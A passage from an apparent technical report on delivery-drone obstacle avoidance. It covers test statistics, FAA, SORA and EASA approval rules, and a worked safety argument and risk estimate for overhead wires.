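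For each of the six combinations of obstacle and time of day, 59 clean flights give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. These separate figures are more useful than a pooled one. Pooling all 354 flights would lower the bound to 0.8%, but that figure would apply only where the drone meets all six combinations equally often.

Some misses are likely, because a drone with a true miss rate of 1% in every situation has only a 3% chance of completing all 354 flights without one. The team could instead plan 93 flights per situation and allow one miss in each, which gives the same 5% bound. It must choose this rule before the first flight rather than switch to it after seeing a miss.

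For every failure, the testers compare the raw data with and without the obstacle, then check the detector's output and the time of the braking command to determine which of the three failures occurred. If the sensors get no usable signal from the cable in the evening, the maker has to add a sensor such as radar or stop evening deliveries to gardens with overhead cables.

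## Meeting the rules for approval

The US and the European Union both have detailed requirements for keeping drones away from other aircraft, but they mostly let the operator decide what evidence to provide about avoiding cables, cranes and windows. An aviation authority may therefore never ask how often a drone stopped for a cable in the maker's test flights.

### The US exemption route

A US delivery company has to complete the FAA's five-phase certification for small air carriers, called Part 135, and get an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. The FAA can also authorise a drone without an airworthiness certificate, after weighing the risk, under a law known as section 44807. The agency has used this power extensively, according to Federal Register (2026).

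The FAA's *Section 44807* lists what a petition should contain where relevant, including emergency procedures, flight history with any accidents, and a safety risk analysis for operations such as package delivery. That analysis should cover ground obstacles, but the list does not specify a minimum detection distance or a maximum miss rate.

The requirements for avoiding other aircraft are more explicit. US rule § 91.113(b) normally requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, which a pilot in a distant control room can't do by eye. The FAA therefore grants an exemption, and later issues the operations specifications that permit deliveries in a particular area. Amazon asked to use the detect-and-avoid system on its earlier MK27-2 drone "to de-conflict with other aircraft" without human observers, according to the summary in the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023). In a petition described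 by the FAA, UPS's drone subsidiary proposed two other methods, observers who watch the airspace and a surveillance system on the ground, neither of which is meant to find a cable over a customer's garden.

Amazon described the system more broadly in its publicity. After the company received more permissions in 2024, The Robot Report relayed its statement that the onboard system was there to detect and avoid obstacles. FLYING's *Amazon Delivery Drones Take Flight in Arizona With FAA Approval* reports that the FAA also approved the MK30 to fly beyond the pilot's sight in Arizona using detect and avoid. Two MK30s later hit the same crane there. An approval based on detect and avoid therefore does not assure a buyer that a drone can avoid cranes.

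An individual exemption can still include conditions about obstacles, so each operator has to read its own. Operators can also get approval through a newer type of waiver, under section 927 of a 2024 law. In November 2026, the FAA used it to let the company Skyways fly from Louisiana to an oil platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

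### The proposed Part 108

Part 108 would replace most of these case-by-case approvals with standing rules. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months from then to issue the final rule. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July 2026 and was still doing so on 3 December, four days before the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The details below come from the proposal and may change.

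The proposed detect-and-avoid provisions are about avoiding other aircraft. Drones would have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, and to all crewed aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. In that airspace and over those areas, drones would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Elsewhere, they could detect aircraft largely with a radio receiver, which can't detect wires.

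Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a training company, describes detect and avoid under Part 108 as covering "aircraft and other obstacles", but the FAA's own summary of those sections doesn't support including "other obstacles". Operators would separately need approval for the areas where they fly. Pilot Institute says this would let the FAA consider potential ground obstacles there, though it would be a check on planning rather than on the drone's sensors.

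One provision, for "shielded operations", would bring drones closer to obstacles by letting them fly within 50 feet (15 m) of power lines, bridges and similar structures with the owner's permission. The rationale is that crewed aircraft rarely fly there, which crop-spraying pilots dispute. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites research showing that spray aircraft regularly pass within 25 feet of power lines and, on an average flight curve, come within 3 to 6 feet when climbing out of a field. A drone beside a line therefore has to avoid both the wire and any aircraft crossing it, and avoiding one may take it into the other, much as an MK30 at Pendleton hit a cart while avoiding another drone.

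ASSURE, a university research programme funded by the FAA, studied shielded flight and assessed the risk of hitting infrastructure as well as aircraft. However, the FAA's proposed detect-and-avoid rules don't set a test for the risk of hitting infrastructure.

The manufacturer would declare that the drone's design complies with technical standards accepted by the FAA. Any measurable requirement for detecting wires would probably have to come from one of those standards. Pilot Institute also describes a requirement for stable flight in abnormal conditions such as bad weather or equipment failure. An unfamiliar object in front of a working camera is neither, so this requirement wouldn't specify how the drone should respond to one.

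Manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request. To help investigators work out why a drone missed an obstacle, the data would need to include detector output as well as position and speed.

### SORA, the European risk assessment

An operator that wants to fly a delivery drone beyond the pilot's sight in the EU usually applies to its national aviation authority with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). An international group of aviation authorities developed the method, and EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025 as an accepted way to meet the EU's drone regulation.

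The operator first rates the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, from ARC-a (lowest) to ARC-d. Together, the two ratings give a level from I to VI that determines how strong the safety evidence must be.

If the hypothetical delivery drone is 2 m across and flies over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, its ground risk is 6. If a well-proven parachute lowers that to 4 and the air risk is ARC-b, the level is III. Doubling the number of overhead cables on every street would not change the level, because neither rating depends on cables.

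SORA sets measurable targets for detecting aircraft. An ARC-b operation should be able to detect about half of all aircraft in the surrounding airspace, and an ARC-c operation about 90%. SORA sets no equivalent percentage for wires, and instead addresses obstacles through the operator's site description and flight procedures. The operator must also plan for abnormal situations and keep the drone from leaving its assigned area, but doesn't have to define what the drone does when an unfamiliar object appears in its camera's view.

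### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA deals with trained software separately, in a 2024 concept paper that sets out "learning assurance", a process for showing that a trained model is fit for its purpose. The process can apply to a model that finds aircraft or one that finds cables.

The applicant first defines the model's operating domain as a list of measurable conditions. For a wire detector, these might be three ranges of wire thickness, four backgrounds, three light levels and four distances, which give 144 combinations. The applicant then has to show that the data cover the domain (completeness) and that conditions appear in the data about as often as in service (representativeness). A set of 50,000 images would average about 350 per combination, but none might show a thin cable against a hedge at dusk. Counting the images in each combination would reveal this gap.

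The check works only for conditions someone has listed. If nobody lists the angle of the wire, the data can pass without including any diagonal wires.

EASA also expects applicants to monitor the model in flight and to keep assessing its safety in service. This comes closer than the other rules to dealing with unfamiliar input, but the applicant still chooses how the system responds. Depending on the system, a monitor that alerts a pilot or one that stops the drone could be acceptable.

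The concept paper covers only models that assist people or work in a team with them. A delivery drone that detects a cable and brakes without human involvement may therefore fall outside its scope. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, with much the same scope and approach. The proposal isn't binding, so an applicant should check what EASA has adopted since then and reach an early agreement with the agency on how to treat a more autonomous function.

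The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in late 2025. The first edition is meant for models that learn from labelled data and don't change in flight, which includes most obstacle detectors. It describes how to develop and check such a model but doesn't specify how many wires the model must find. A supplier that claims to follow the standard should state which version it used, since drafts can change.

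### Performance targets or fixed obstacle tests

| Rule | Other aircraft | Ground obstacles | Measurable detection requirement | Defined behaviour on unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Yes | In the risk analysis | No general one, though an exemption may add conditions | No |
| Proposed Part 108 | Yes | Mainly in the approval of flight areas | Left largely to accepted standards | No |
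| SORA | Yes | In site descriptions and procedures | For aircraft only | No |
| EASA machine-learning guidance | If the model detects them | If the model detects them | The applicant sets it | Monitoring, with a response the applicant chooses |
| SAE/EUROCAE draft | If the model detects them | If the model detects them | The applicant sets it | The applicant defines it |

The US Department of Transportation calls Part 108 "performance-based", meaning that it sets the required result and lets the applicant choose the method. Some participants in the FAA's January 2026 listening sessions favoured this approach because drone technology changes quickly and a rule tied to one technology would hold it back.

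There are also good engineering reasons not to set one fixed rule for all drones. With the reaction time and braking assumed throughout this report, a drone needs 2.8 m to stop from 4 m/s and 70 m from 25 m/s. A rule that every drone must detect wires from 30 m would demand far more than the slow drone needs, yet the fast one still couldn't stop in time. A fixed rule could also force an operator to add a sensor when flying well above all the wires would be safer. Developers can also tune their software to the particular cable used in a published test.

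However, a performance-based rule needs a performance figure, and none of the rules in the table has one for wires. Without that figure, two reviewers can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and a buyer can't compare two approved drones. Crewed-aviation groups have made the same complaint about detecting aircraft. *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry association VAI, asks for detect-and-avoid capabilities to be "adequately defined". After the Tolleson crashes, the pilots' association AOPA declined to speculate on the cause but told the FAA that the crashes raised "appropriate questions about the collision avoidance technology".

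The case for a fixed test is strongest for wires, because they are common and well known, and a tester can buy one, measure it and hang it up. A regulator could leave the choice of sensor open and require that the drone, flying at its maximum speed for the phase of flight being tested, stop at least 0.5 m from wires of stated thicknesses, by day and by night. A slow drone could then pass with a short-range sensor, while a fast one would need a better sensor or a lower speed limit. An operator that plans flights to avoid wires could apply to skip the test, but would have to show how often the planning fails.

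For unfamiliar objects, a regulator could instead require tests with objects withheld from the developers, and a written fallback for each type of alarm.

### An approval argument for overhead wires

Evidence can support a claim such as "In daylight, on approved routes, the drone stays at least 0.5 m from every overhead wire at least 8 mm thick," but "The drone keeps clear of overhead wires" is too vague to approve. The specific claim leaves thinner wires outside the operating domain, so something other than the sensors has to keep the drone away from them.

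Suppose the maker has added an upward-facing radar to its delivery drone because both of Amazon's cable strikes happened during the climb. The drone climbs at 2 m/s and needs 1 m to stop, so the radar has to detect a wire from at least 1.5 m away. The argument could look like this:

| Step | Evidence | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise routes stay well above mapped lines | Utility records, a survey of line heights and logs of position error | A line is missing from the records |
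| Staff reject gardens with a wire near the delivery path | A trial in which staff found all of 59 known wires | Leaves hide the wire, or someone puts it up later |
| The drone climbs along its line of descent | Position logs from flights in gusty wind | The drone drifts while it releases the parcel |
| The radar stops the climb below a wire the survey missed | 59 test climbs without a failure, toward different wires | The wire returns a weak echo at that angle |
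| If the radar fails, the drone hovers and alerts a pilot | Flights with the radar switched off at each stage | The radar stops detecting wires but reports no fault |

The maker must provide the same evidence for a downward-facing sensor used during descent. If a trained network interprets the radar data, the maker must also show that its training data cover the domain. A simple rule that treats any strong echo as an obstacle avoids this extra requirement, but it may stop the drone for leaves.

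The two trials make it possible to estimate the remaining risk. With no failures in 59 attempts, the 95% upper bound is 5% for wires missed by the survey and 5% for wires missed by the radar. Suppose that one garden in 50 has a wire near the delivery path, and that a wire missed by both is actually in the drone's way one time in ten. The upper estimate is then

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005

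or one strike in 200,000 deliveries. A fleet that makes 6,000 deliveries a day would hit a wire about once a month. An authority might reasonably refuse that, and ask for more trials to lower the two bounds or for a design that survives a strike.

The multiplication is also the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that the radar is no more likely to miss the wires people overlook than any others. A thin, dark cable that runs through a tree is hard for a person to notice, and its radar echo may be lost among those from the branches. If the radar misses half of the overlooked wires instead of 5%, the estimate rises to one strike in 20,000 deliveries, or about two a week for the same fleet. Another 59 test climbs toward wires that are easy to detect would not rule out this higher miss rate.

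The maker can test the assumption directly by having a second team survey the same gardens, then testing the radar on the wires that only the second team found. In an older neighbourhood where half the gardens have overhead wires and the first team misses 5% of them, one garden in 40 would supply a suitable wire. Finding 59 such wires would mean surveying about 2,400 gardens. This is expensive, but an operator planning thousands of deliveries a day has to survey many of those gardens anyway. The test would still leave out wires that both teams missed, so after approval the operator should log every wire the radar detects that wasn't in the survey, and stop deliveries nearby until someone has checked why it was missed.
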